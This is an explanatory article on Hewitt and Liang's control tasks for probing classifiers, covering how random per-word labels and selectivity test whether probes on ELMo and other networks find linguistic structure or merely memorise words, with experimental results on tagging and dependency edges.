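# Control tasks for probing classifiers: does a probe find structure or memorise its task?

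## What is a probe, and why can its high accuracy mislead?

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of a text or an image from the numbers inside a neural network. The property may be a word's part of speech, a sentence's tense or the class of an object in a photograph. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, counts probes among the prominent tools for interpreting neural models of language. The usual reasoning is that if a probe predicts the property accurately, the network must encode it.

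A probe's high accuracy can mislead because researchers train the probe on correct answers, and it may have learned the task from those answers rather than found anything in the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking this by giving the same words random labels and measuring how well the same kind of probe predicts them.

### Words, vectors and layers

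Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. The Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text on which much of this research relies, uses 45 such labels, or tags. The sentence "They play well in the new play" has seven word tokens (occurrences of words) but only six word types (distinct words), because "play" occurs twice. The first "play" is a verb and the second is a noun, which only the surrounding words show.

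A neural network for language turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's vectors to compute a new vector for each token, called the token's representation at that layer. Older methods such as GloVe gave every word type a single vector, regardless of the sentence. Networks of the late 2010s produced contextual representations, in which two tokens of "play" get different vectors when their contexts differ.

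ELMo, the network in Hewitt and Liang's study, is of this later kind. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built it from two language models, one that predicts the next word from the words before it and one that predicts the previous word from the words after it. Both are LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory from each word to the next. ELMo's bottom layer computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone. In each of the two contextual layers above it, a token's representation joins the forward model's vector to the backward model's. Peters and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of "play" in GloVe were a mixture of "playing", "game", "players" and "football", whereas ELMo's vectors separated a fielder's play in baseball from a play on Broadway.

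### How researchers train a probe

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure in three steps. They trained a translation system, ran annotated sentences through it and stored the vector for each word, then trained a separate classifier to predict the word's tag from that vector. They froze the translation system's weights before the last step, so training the classifier could not add grammatical information to the vectors. They used the classifier's accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representations.

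The simplest classifier for the job is a linear probe. For a representation $h$ it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights per tag and $b$ one constant per tag. Each tag gets a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer the formula, leaving out the constants, is

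$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. That small non-linear step lets the probe react to combinations of features which no single weighted sum can capture. It also comes with many more weights. ELMo's contextual vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, and an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million.

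Hewitt and Liang also used a harder task, dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, every word except the root has one other word as its grammatical parent. In the example, the parent of "They" is the verb "play", and the parent of "new" is the noun "play". The probe must pick each word's parent from all the words in the sentence. It pairs the word's vector $h_i$ with the vector $h_j$ of each candidate and scores the pair. The counterpart of a linear probe here is a bilinear probe, which computes the score as $h_j^{\top} A h_i$, where $A$ is a single weight matrix. The probe chooses each word's parent separately, so its choices may not form a valid tree.

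The usual score for both tasks is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on sentences not used to train the probe. These scores are high on ELMo. Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tag the Penn Treebank and reached 97.3 per cent on the first contextual layer and 96.8 on the second. The purpose-built taggers they listed scored between 97.3 and 97.8. They called this a "direct test" of the representations because a linear classifier adds so little capacity.

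### How a probe can succeed without encoded grammar

A probe can be accurate even if the network has no grasp of grammar, because the network's representation may preserve the whole sentence. Suppose that some function $g$ recovers the sentence $x$ from the representation $h$, and that the labelling task is a function $f$ from sentences to labels. Then $f(g(h))$ gives the right labels for every sentence, whether $f$ is tagging, parsing or an arbitrary rule. The probe only has to be flexible enough to approximate this combined function and see enough labelled examples to learn it.

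Hewitt's companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares probing a model to training a network to name the objects in a camera's pictures. The network can learn to do this, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify images.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use a result from information theory, that a layer cannot add information about the input. If probe accuracy measured the amount of information, no layer would score higher than the raw input. Yet in their experiments on image classifiers, probes did better on deeper layers. They conclude that a network's job is to put information into a convenient form, and illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from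 the photograph. "Encodes" in a probing study therefore has to mean something like "makes easy to read off", and how easy depends on the probe.

For tagging, a probe does not need the whole sentence, because most English words nearly always carry the same tag. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave every word in the Penn Treebank's test section the tag that it had most often in the training section. This rule ignores context, but it was right for 89.9 per cent of tokens. They also gave each word type a random vector and trained a probe on those vectors. Random vectors contain no grammar, but the probe still scored about 90 per cent because it had memorised which vector went with which tag.

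Testing on held-out sentences does little to rule out memorisation, because most of the words in them also appeared in training. A probe that has stored "the" as a determiner can label it correctly in a new sentence. So it is mostly the gain from 90 to 97 per cent that can count as evidence of grammar in context, and the headline figure of 97 doesn't show how small that gain is.

The blog post uses a toy example to show how memorising words can make a probe's accuracy misleading. A language has three parts of speech, but a network distinguishes only two classes of words, grouping two of the parts of speech together. A probe given only the network's classes will confuse those two, and its errors will show that the network doesn't separate them. But if the vectors also identify the word, the probe can memorise which words belong to which part of speech and separate the two itself. Its accuracy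 then rises, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network distinguishes all three parts of speech.

### Simple probes or complex ones

Between 2016 and 2019 researchers disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Alain and Bengio used linear probes because the last layer of an ordinary image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the earlier layers towards making the classes linearly separable. They also worried about overfitting. Large networks can fit even random labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a probe that could do the same would give "entirely meaningless" measurements. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues also chose linear probes for seventeen language tasks, to find out what a probe could extract easily.

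The argument for MLP probes is that a network may store a property in a form that a linear classifier can't easily extract. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, collected 100,000 training sentences for each of their ten tasks so that they could train larger probes, in case the sentence vectors encoded the properties non-linearly. Belinkov and colleagues argued that if representations are good, a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from them. They also tried a linear probe and found similar trends at lower accuracy, which suggests that the choice of probe matters less for ranking layers or networks than for claims about how much any one of them encodes.

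Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on ELMo scored 29.4 at detecting grammatical errors, while an MLP probe scored 47.5. At naming the phrase three levels above a word in the syntax tree, the probes scored 67.5 and 78.8. They saw that a linear probe may fail either because the representation lacks the information or because the probe lacks the capacity to extract it. The MLP's improvement is just as ambiguous, since its hidden layer may have uncovered structure that the linear probe missed, or it may have learned to do more of the task itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) still lists this ambiguity among the concerns about larger probes, along with their need for more training data.

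Accuracy alone cannot settle the dispute, since both sides predict that the larger probe will score higher. High accuracy can mislead even when the probe is linear. Liu and colleagues' linear probe reached 90.5 per cent on Penn Treebank tagging from GloVe vectors, which are the same for every occurrence of a word.

### The random-representation baseline

Researchers knew about the problem, and one defence was to design the task carefully. When Conneau and colleagues probed for the tense of a sentence's main verb, they made sure that no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences. A simple classifier that used only which words occurred was still right 77.7 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense.

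The main defence was the random-representation baseline, in which researchers train the same probe on vectors from an untrained network and credit the real network only with what it scores above that. This baseline was surprisingly hard to beat. Conneau and colleagues tested encoders on detecting sentences in which one noun or verb had been swapped for another. An LSTM encoder with random weights and pretrained word vectors scored 73.3 per cent, while the same encoder trained on English–French translation scored 73.2 per cent.

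Zhang and Bowman made the most thorough study of this baseline. They trained LSTMs of similar size on four objectives: language modelling, translation, predicting the next sentence, and autoencoding, in which the network reproduces its own input. The training text came from a single source and ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences. They also included untrained LSTMs with random weights. They then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units on each network to tag the Penn Treebank, using all, 10 per cent or 1 per cent of the labelled sentences.

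| Share of the probe's training data | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the best trained network, a language model that reads in both directions, scored about three points higher than an untrained one. With 1 per cent of the data, the gap was twenty points, and the untrained network fell below the simple rule of giving each word its usual tag. The gap also widened on a finer-grained grammatical task with 1,327 labels. The trained network scored 93.1 and the untrained one 85.4 with all the data, compared with 83.9 and 62.0 with 1 per cent.

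Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe on an untrained network identifies the words near the token and memorises which tags go with which combinations, which takes a lot of examples. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a token's vector, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so training had made neighbouring words harder to recover from the vectors, even though it made tags easier to recover. This is good evidence that the trained networks' lead in tagging does not come from memorised word combinations. It is weaker evidence about where the other 94 points of accuracy come from, since a probe can evidently get those from a network that contains no learned grammar.

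The experiment also shows a weakness in the baseline, because the result depends on how much data the probe gets. When the probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, every autoencoder scored below the untrained networks, so by this standard autoencoding teaches a network nothing about parts of speech. But the first layer of every autoencoder scored above the untrained networks when the probe was trained on only 1 per cent of the sentences, and neither amount of data is obviously the right one to use.

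Probes can also score equally on two networks whose representations contain different information. A probe may reach 94 per cent on an untrained network by memorising words. If words are harder to recognise in a trained network's vectors, a probe that reaches 94 per cent there must be relying on something else, but subtracting the untrained baseline would give zero and hide this difference. The baseline changes the representation and keeps the probe, so, as *Designing and Interpreting Probes* points out, it does not directly measure how much the probe can do on its own. Measuring that requires keeping the representation and changing the task to one the network cannot have learned, as Hewitt and Liang do with random labels.

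## How is a control task built, and what does selectivity measure?

A control task keeps the sentences, vectors and set of possible labels of a real task, but replaces the correct labels with arbitrary ones. Each word type gets one random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Researchers then train a second probe of the same kind on these labels. Its held-out accuracy shows how accurate such a probe can be only by recognising words and remembering their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

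### Drawing a label for each word

Hewitt and Liang write a real task as a function that maps a sentence of $T$ words to $T$ outputs:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$$

Every output comes from a finite set, which for the Penn Treebank is the 45 tags, numbered 1 to 45. To build the control task, they go through the vocabulary and draw a "control behaviour" $C(v)$ for each word type $v$, independently of all the other words. For tagging, the behaviour is simply one of the 45 numbers. They then label every token by looking up its type:

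$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T))$$

The same lookup table labels the training sentences and the test sentences.

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure, meaning that a token's label depends only on its word type, and randomness, meaning that each type's label is drawn independently at random. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains why a control needs both. No network can have learned the labels before the probe is trained, because they are random, but the probe can still learn them because each word type always has the same label.

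Labelling words by their first letter would give the task structure but not randomness. ELMo builds its lowest-layer vectors from spelling, so those vectors might already separate the labels, and a high score would then partly reflect ELMo. If every token instead got its own random label, the task would have no structure, so the probe would have no rule to learn.

Drawing the labels independently also prevents the probe from generalising between similar words. On the real task, a probe that has learned to label "cat" as a noun will often label "dog" correctly too, because the network gives the two words similar vectors. On the control task, the label of "cat" carries no information about the label of "dog", so the probe has to learn each word separately. To succeed, it must identify each word from its vector and have enough capacity to store the word's label.

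Hewitt and Liang draw the control labels according to how often each tag occurs in the corpus, though they say the exact distribution isn't crucial. This makes the two tasks about equally easy to guess. Suppose that 13 per cent of tokens are singular nouns. A probe that always predicts "singular noun" scores 13 per cent on the real task, and one that always predicts the corresponding label on the control task also scores about 13 per cent. If the 45 labels were equally likely, the control guess would be right only about 2 per cent of the time, and a probe that had learned nothing could show a selectivity of 11 points. The match holds only on average over many draws, because all the tokens of a very common word such as "the" get the same randomly drawn label.

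### Two example sentences

Hewitt and Liang illustrate the construction with two short sentences.

| First sentence | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | adverb | end punctuation |
| Control label | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| **Second sentence** | **The** | **dog** | **ran** | **after** | **!** |
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | preposition | end punctuation |
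| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

"The" and "ran" both have the label 10 in both sentences, although one is a determiner and the other a verb. "Cat" and "dog" are both nouns but have different labels, and "dog" has the same label as the adverb "quickly". The full stop and the exclamation mark have the same real tag but different control labels, so knowing English grammar doesn't help predict the control labels.

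Context doesn't help a probe predict the control labels either. In "They play well in the new play", the real task gives the two tokens of "play" different tags, and a good representation has to separate them. The control task gives both tokens the same label, so a probe does best if it ignores whatever distinguishes the verb from the noun.

Suppose a probe is trained only on the first sentence and memorises it perfectly. In the second sentence, it can give the correct control labels for "The" and "ran", but it can do no better than chance on the other three words. On the real task, it might still tag "dog" correctly because the vector for "dog" resembles the one for "cat".

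### The version for dependency trees

Dependency edge prediction needs different behaviours because the answer is a position in the sentence, and a fixed position such as "word 12" doesn't exist in a sentence of eight words. Hewitt and Liang therefore give each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

They show the result on a fifteen-token sentence: "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday ." In the real tree, the parent of "Committee" is "hold", that of "a" is "hearing" and that of "bill" is "on". Under the control rules, "Committee" attaches to itself, "a" to the capitalised "The", and "bill" to the full stop. The lower-case "the" also attaches to the full stop but "The" does not, so the two spellings count as separate word types.

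These arcs do not form a tree, and they can make a word its own parent, which is impossible in a real tree. The outputs are still comparable, because the real task doesn't require a tree either. But recognising words is not enough for the dependency control, because to attach a word to the end of the sentence, the probe must also tell from the candidates' vectors which one comes last.

### The best score a memoriser can reach

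Even a probe with a perfect memory cannot get every control label right, because some words in the test sentences never appeared in training. Their labels are independent draws, so the probe can only guess. Let $u$ be the share of test tokens whose word type is new, and let $c$ be the rate at which guessing succeeds on them. The perfect memoriser gets all of the remaining $1-u$ right, so its expected accuracy is

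$$(1-u) + uc = 1 - u(1-c)$$

For example, if 3 per cent of test tokens are new words and the probe guesses their labels correctly 13 per cent of the time, the ceiling is $1 - 0.03 \times 0.87$, or 97.4 per cent. In the dependency control, a guess among three rules is right about a third of the time, so the ceiling with the same share of new words is 98 per cent.

The ceiling on control accuracy falls as the training set shrinks. If a small training set leaves 20 per cent of test tokens unseen, a perfect memoriser scores only 82.6 per cent. Researchers who train probes on less data should therefore calculate the ceiling before interpreting a drop in control accuracy, since part of the drop would happen with any probe.

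Accuracy is measured over tokens, so common words count far more than rare ones. A probe may therefore score 70 per cent on the control task by memorising a much smaller share of the vocabulary, made up of the words that occur most often.

### Reading selectivity

For a given kind of probe and a given representation,

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

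The two accuracies come from two separately trained probes with the same design and settings. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), which applies the method to tagging with 17 parts of speech, also trains both probes for the same number of steps. In Belinkov's notation, selectivity depends on the probe, the network, the network's training data, and the probe's real and control datasets, so it is not a property of the network alone.

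Suppose two probes both tag 97 per cent of tokens correctly, but one scores 60 per cent on the control task and the other scores 95 per cent. Their selectivities are 37 and 2 percentage points.

The probe with a selectivity of 37 is poor at learning arbitrary labels but good at predicting real tags. The vectors must therefore contain some structure that matches the tags, so that the probe does not have to learn every word separately. This structure need not involve context, since vectors that merely grouped nouns with nouns would also help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes further, taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is reasonable only if "encodes" means that the probe can learn the property more easily than a random labelling of words.

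The probe with a selectivity of 2 could have reached much of its score by memorising words, but it may not have. Even if the vectors separate the parts of speech very clearly, a probe with enough capacity to store a random table would still score highly on both tasks. Near-zero selectivity therefore doesn't show why accuracy is high, and it gives little evidence about whether the representation contains the property.

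Selectivity can be negative, and Hewitt and Liang report values as low as −9.0 for dependency edges. This happens when a probe is more accurate on the control task's arbitrary rule than on the real task. For example, Zhang and Bowman's lookup table, which gives each word its most frequent tag, scored only 89.9 per cent because it ignores context. No word's label depends on context in a control task, so a lookup table would reach the ceiling of 97.4 per cent in the example above, giving a selectivity of −7.5.

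Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, not how much of its real-task score comes from memory. The lookup table scores 97.4 on the control task but 89.9 on the real task, so under the second reading memory would account for more points than the table scored. The real task may require more than memory, or memory may help less with it.

### Why the label belongs to the word and not to the example

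Many studies use a simpler procedure, label shuffling, which gives each example its own random label. Some authors call this a control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, and omits the condition that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. Without that condition, the probe can't apply anything it learns in training to the test set.

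To see this, suppose that the training and test sets share no items and that label $k$ has probability $p_k$. The label of a test example is independent of its vector and of everything the probe saw in training. If the probe gives answer $k$ with frequency $q_k$, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_k q_k\, p_k \le \max_k p_k$$

When the labels are shuffled, no probe's expected accuracy on held-out examples is higher than that of always giving the most common label. This holds for a linear probe and for a network with a billion weights, even one that has memorised every training example. "Selectivity" is then roughly accuracy on the real task minus chance, so it cannot show that one probe memorises more than another.

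Memorisation of shuffled labels shows up in training accuracy, which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving each photograph a random class. The table compares networks trained without weight decay or random cropping, two common ways to limit overfitting.

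| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| AlexNet | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new photographs stayed within a percentage point of the 10 per cent expected from guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks could represent only simple rules, their training error on the random labels would have been high. Their test error would have been high whatever rules they could represent.

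Zhang and colleagues relate their experiment to Rademacher complexity, a measure from statistical learning theory. For a class $F$ of functions that output either −1 or 1, and $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$R(F) = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \max_{f \in F} \frac{s_1 f(x_1) + \dots + s_n f(x_n)}{n}$$

where the toss of a fair coin makes each $s_i$ either +1 or −1. It is the average agreement between the coin tosses and the best-fitting function in the class, and it approaches 1 if the class can fit any labelling. This too is a measure of fit to the training examples. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their control tasks from such experiments on the ground that a control task has a strong structure of its own, only not a linguistic one. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, do shuffle labels token by token, and accordingly score their probes on the training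 set.

Label shuffling with held-out accuracy is still useful for a different purpose, which is to test whether a classifier has found a real connection between data and labels. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this use. Researchers shuffle the labels many times, retrain the classifier each time, and check how often it does as well as it did on the true labels. If it often does, the original result may be luck, which is a serious possibility with small datasets. If 90 per cent of the examples have the same label, the shuffled scores will be near 90 per cent too, and a real score of 91 will look less impressive. If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores clearly above the share of the most common label, information has probably leaked from the test set into training, for instance through duplicate examples that still share a label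 after shuffling.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, uses shuffling in this way and averages over ten permutations. For numerical predictions, it replaces selectivity with one minus the ratio of the real probe's error to the control error. An error of 200 kilometres against a control error of 1,000 kilometres would score 0.8. Because shuffled targets follow no rule, this score measures how much better the probe does than an uninformed guess.

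*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences, and its control accuracies matched the prediction above. On a task with two equally likely answers, the average control accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, with no difference between layers, while probes trained on the real labels scored almost 100 per cent. This rules out leakage and luck, but a probe with far more capacity should have produced the same control accuracies.

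*Cosine Misleads* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of control. The study trained linear probes on the internal vectors of a vision-language model to predict the correct answers (A, B, C or D) to 191 questions about images. It then retrained the probes with a random letter assigned to each question. At the point where the model produces its answer, selectivity was above 25 points in all five versions of the model, and the study concludes that probe capacity alone cannot explain the probes' accuracy. But each question was assigned its letter separately and the probes were tested on questions left out of training, so a probe of any capacity had an expected accuracy of 25 per cent on the random letters.

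That study also drew its random letters with equal probability, although the real answers were unevenly distributed. A was correct for 71 of the 191 questions, so always answering A would score 37 per cent. The probes scored between 48.7 and 69.1 per cent on the real answers, which is still higher, but comparing those scores with 25 per cent overstates the margin. Shuffling the real answers among the questions would have kept their proportions and given a fairer baseline.

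Hewitt and Liang's control tasks need items that recur, so that a probe can memorise an item's label in training and be tested on the same item later. Words recur naturally, but whole sentences and exam questions mostly occur once. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of sentences.

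## What did the first experiments find?

Hewitt and Liang presented their experiments at EMNLP-IJCNLP in November 2019. Linear and MLP probes on ELMo tagged words about equally well, but the MLP probes were much better at learning random labels. Probes on ELMo's second contextual layer were slightly less accurate at tagging than probes on the first, but clearly more selective. Later work supports the difference between linear and MLP probes, but the comparison of layers is harder to interpret.

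### Data, network and probes

Hewitt and Liang used the standard training, development and test split of the Penn Treebank. They trained probes on 39,832 sentences and measured accuracy on the development sentences. For the dependency task, they converted the treebank's phrase-structure trees into dependency trees in the Stanford Dependencies scheme. The representations came from a version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words. Most experiments used only the first contextual layer, because Liu and colleagues had found that this layer transferred best to a wide range of tasks, including tagging and syntax.

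The first experiments compared three kinds of probe on each task. For tagging, these were a linear probe and MLP probes with one and two hidden layers. For dependency edges, a bilinear probe replaced the linear one. The dependency MLPs join the vectors of the word and the candidate parent into a single list of 2,048 numbers and use it to compute a score for the pair.

By default, each hidden layer had 1,000 units and nothing else limited the probe's complexity. The learning rate halved after every pass through the data that failed to improve the loss on the development sentences, and training stopped after four such passes in a row. The final accuracies were measured on the same development sentences, so they may be slightly too high.

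### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

The table gives the results for the default probes on ELMo's first contextual layer. For the tagging MLP with two hidden layers, the selectivity and the gap between the two accuracies differ by 0.1, presumably because of rounding.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
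| Tagging | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's greater flexibility may explain the small gain on tagging, in which case the gain isn't evidence about ELMo. Their evidence doesn't prove this, because low selectivity doesn't show how a probe reached its accuracy.

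The linear probe also had high control accuracy. It learned the arbitrary labels well enough to label 71.2 per cent of tokens in new sentences correctly, even though Peters and colleagues had called linear tagging a direct test of ELMo's representations. The linear probe's selectivity of 26 is high only compared with that of the MLPs.

### Why the probes have room to memorise

A probe that memorises the control task has to store one label per word type. Chen and Manning (2014), in *A Fast and Accurate Dependency Parser using Neural Networks*, used the same 39,832 training sentences and counted 44,389 word types in the treebank. The MLP probe with one hidden layer has about 1.07 million weights, or 24 per word type, while the linear probe has about 46,000, or roughly one per word type.

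Choosing one of 45 tags requires at most $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits, so a table of labels for the whole vocabulary needs no more than about 244,000 bits. To hold this table, the MLP would need to store less than a quarter of a bit in each weight, while the linear probe would need to store more than five.

But a linear probe can score well without storing the whole table. If every occurrence of a word had the same vector, a linear probe on 1,024-dimensional vectors could assign any labels to 1,024 word types, provided their vectors were linearly independent. The thousand most common words make up well over half of an ordinary English text, so a probe that learned only those would label most tokens correctly. In practice, ELMo's vectors vary with context, which makes memorising harder, though the probe can also label some words correctly without a perfect fit. We can't predict the 71.2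 from this calculation, but it makes a score of that size unsurprising.

The dependency probes are larger. The bilinear probe's 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about 1.05 million weights, almost as many as the tagging MLP, and the dependency MLP with one hidden layer has about 2.05 million. The bilinear probe is therefore "simple" only by comparison, and Hewitt and Liang note that linear and bilinear probes can themselves memorise a considerable amount.

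### Dependency edges

On dependency edges, the default MLP with one hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and the one with two hidden layers was 4.9 points more accurate. Both MLPs learned the arbitrary control rules about as well as they found grammatical parents, so their selectivity gives no reason to credit the extra accuracy to ELMo rather than to the probe.

Hewitt and Liang nevertheless conclude that ELMo contains some information about syntax trees that a bilinear function cannot extract, because MLPs were still the most accurate dependency probes after tuning for selectivity. Their results support this only weakly. The tuned MLP with one hidden layer scored 90.5, below the tuned bilinear probe's 91.0. Only the MLP with two hidden layers scored higher than the bilinear probe, at 92.8, and its selectivity was just 3.0.

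The paper's text also overstates the bilinear probe's advantage in selectivity. It gives the selectivity without regularisation as 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for the MLP with two hidden layers. In the results table, both numbers belong to probes trained with dropout, a method of limiting complexity, and the default values are 6.6 and 1.9. The default bilinear probe therefore leads the MLPs by 4.7 to 7.3 points, not the 15.4 to 17.4 that the text implies.

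Selectivities are comparable between probes on the same task but not between tasks. The bilinear probe's selectivity on the dependency task is 6.6 and the linear probe's on tagging is 26.0, but this does not mean that the bilinear probe memorises more. Guessing succeeds more often on the dependency control, and the real dependency task is harder than tagging.

### Which limits on the probe helped

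Hewitt and Liang tried five ways of limiting a probe, varying one at a time.

- **Smaller matrices or hidden layers.** They cut the MLPs' hidden layers from 1,000 units to between 2 and 45 for tagging, and to between 5 and 100 for dependency edges. They limited linear and bilinear probes by factoring the weight matrix into two thin matrices, which restricts its rank, the number of independent directions it can use.
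- **Less training data.** They trained on 4,000 or 400 sentences, about 10 and 1 per cent of the total.
- **Weight decay.** They added a penalty for large weights, with strengths from 0.01 to 10.
- **Dropout.** They set a random 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the numbers entering the probe to zero at each training step. For the MLPs, they did the same to the output of each hidden layer.
- **Early stopping.** They ended training after a fixed number of steps, between 1,500 and 50,000, where the default limit was 100,000.

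MLPs with small hidden layers, 10 units for tagging and 50 for dependency edges, kept most of their accuracy and became more selective. Weight decay also helped, especially on dependency edges, but only at the right strength, which would be hard to guess without running a control task. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity on tagging but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges.

The improvement from using less data is partly automatic, because shrinking the training set also lowers the ceiling on control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang take the improvement as a sign that the linguistic task can be learned from fewer examples than the control, which is plausible, since a rule about nouns covers many words.

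Dropout, the most popular way of regularising probes at the time, did not reliably make MLPs selective. The table compares the default probes, probes with 40 per cent dropout, and probes whose limits Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for high accuracy and selectivity. Each cell gives accuracy on the real task, then selectivity.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout | Hand-picked limit |
|---|---|---|---|
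| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Tagging, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Dependency, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| Dependency, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

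With dropout, the tagging MLPs became slightly better at both the real task and the control task. This is probably because researchers use dropout to stop a classifier from learning quirks of the training sentences that don't carry over to new ones, but a memorised word keeps its control label in new sentences. Narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily prevent memorisation, and Hewitt and Liang warn that the usual practice of regularising to narrow that gap is not enough for selectivity.

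Dropout helped the linear probe a little and the bilinear probe a great deal. With dropout, the bilinear probe's selectivity was 16.7, more than twice that of the hand-picked version, though its accuracy was 0.6 points lower. This contradicts Hewitt and Liang's statement that choosing the right probe gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases. Early stopping made little difference on tagging but raised the selectivity of the dependency MLPs.

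The study is inconsistent about the hand-picked settings. The caption of the results table lists a rank or hidden layer size of 10 for all the tagging probes, but one passage in the text lists 45 units for the tagging MLPs. Ten is more likely, since the introduction also recommends 10-dimensional hidden layers.

A linear probe restricted to rank 10 and an MLP with one hidden layer of 10 units had the same number of weights, 10,690 excluding biases. They differed only in that the MLP replaced negative numbers in its hidden layer with zero. The linear probe scored 64.0 on the control task and the MLP scored 80.6. An MLP with 45 hidden units had about 48,000 weights, close to the 46,000 of the unrestricted linear probe, and it also memorised more than that probe, which scored 71.2. Counting weights therefore isn't enough to judge how much a probe can memorise.

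Hewitt and Liang's most consistent finding was that probes with the usual settings were far larger than they needed to be. A tagging MLP lost only 0.1 points of accuracy when its hidden layer shrank from 1,000 units to 10. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, and researchers using them don't have to search for the right limit on the probe's complexity. Hewitt and Liang still allow an MLP for properties that a network may encode non-linearly, with its settings chosen by selectivity as well as accuracy.

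### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

Hewitt and Liang tested whether selective and unselective probes make different errors. They trained ten linear probes and ten MLP probes on tagging, all with default settings, and compared which tags each group confused.

The MLPs' largest improvement over the linear probes was in separating adjectives from nouns inside phrases. In "rental equipment", the treebank and the MLPs tagged "rental" as an adjective, but the linear probes tagged it as a noun. The linear probes made the same mistake with "Kan.-based", an adjective before a company name. The distinction is subtle because English also puts nouns in front of other nouns, and a non-linear probe might legitimately recover it from a good representation.

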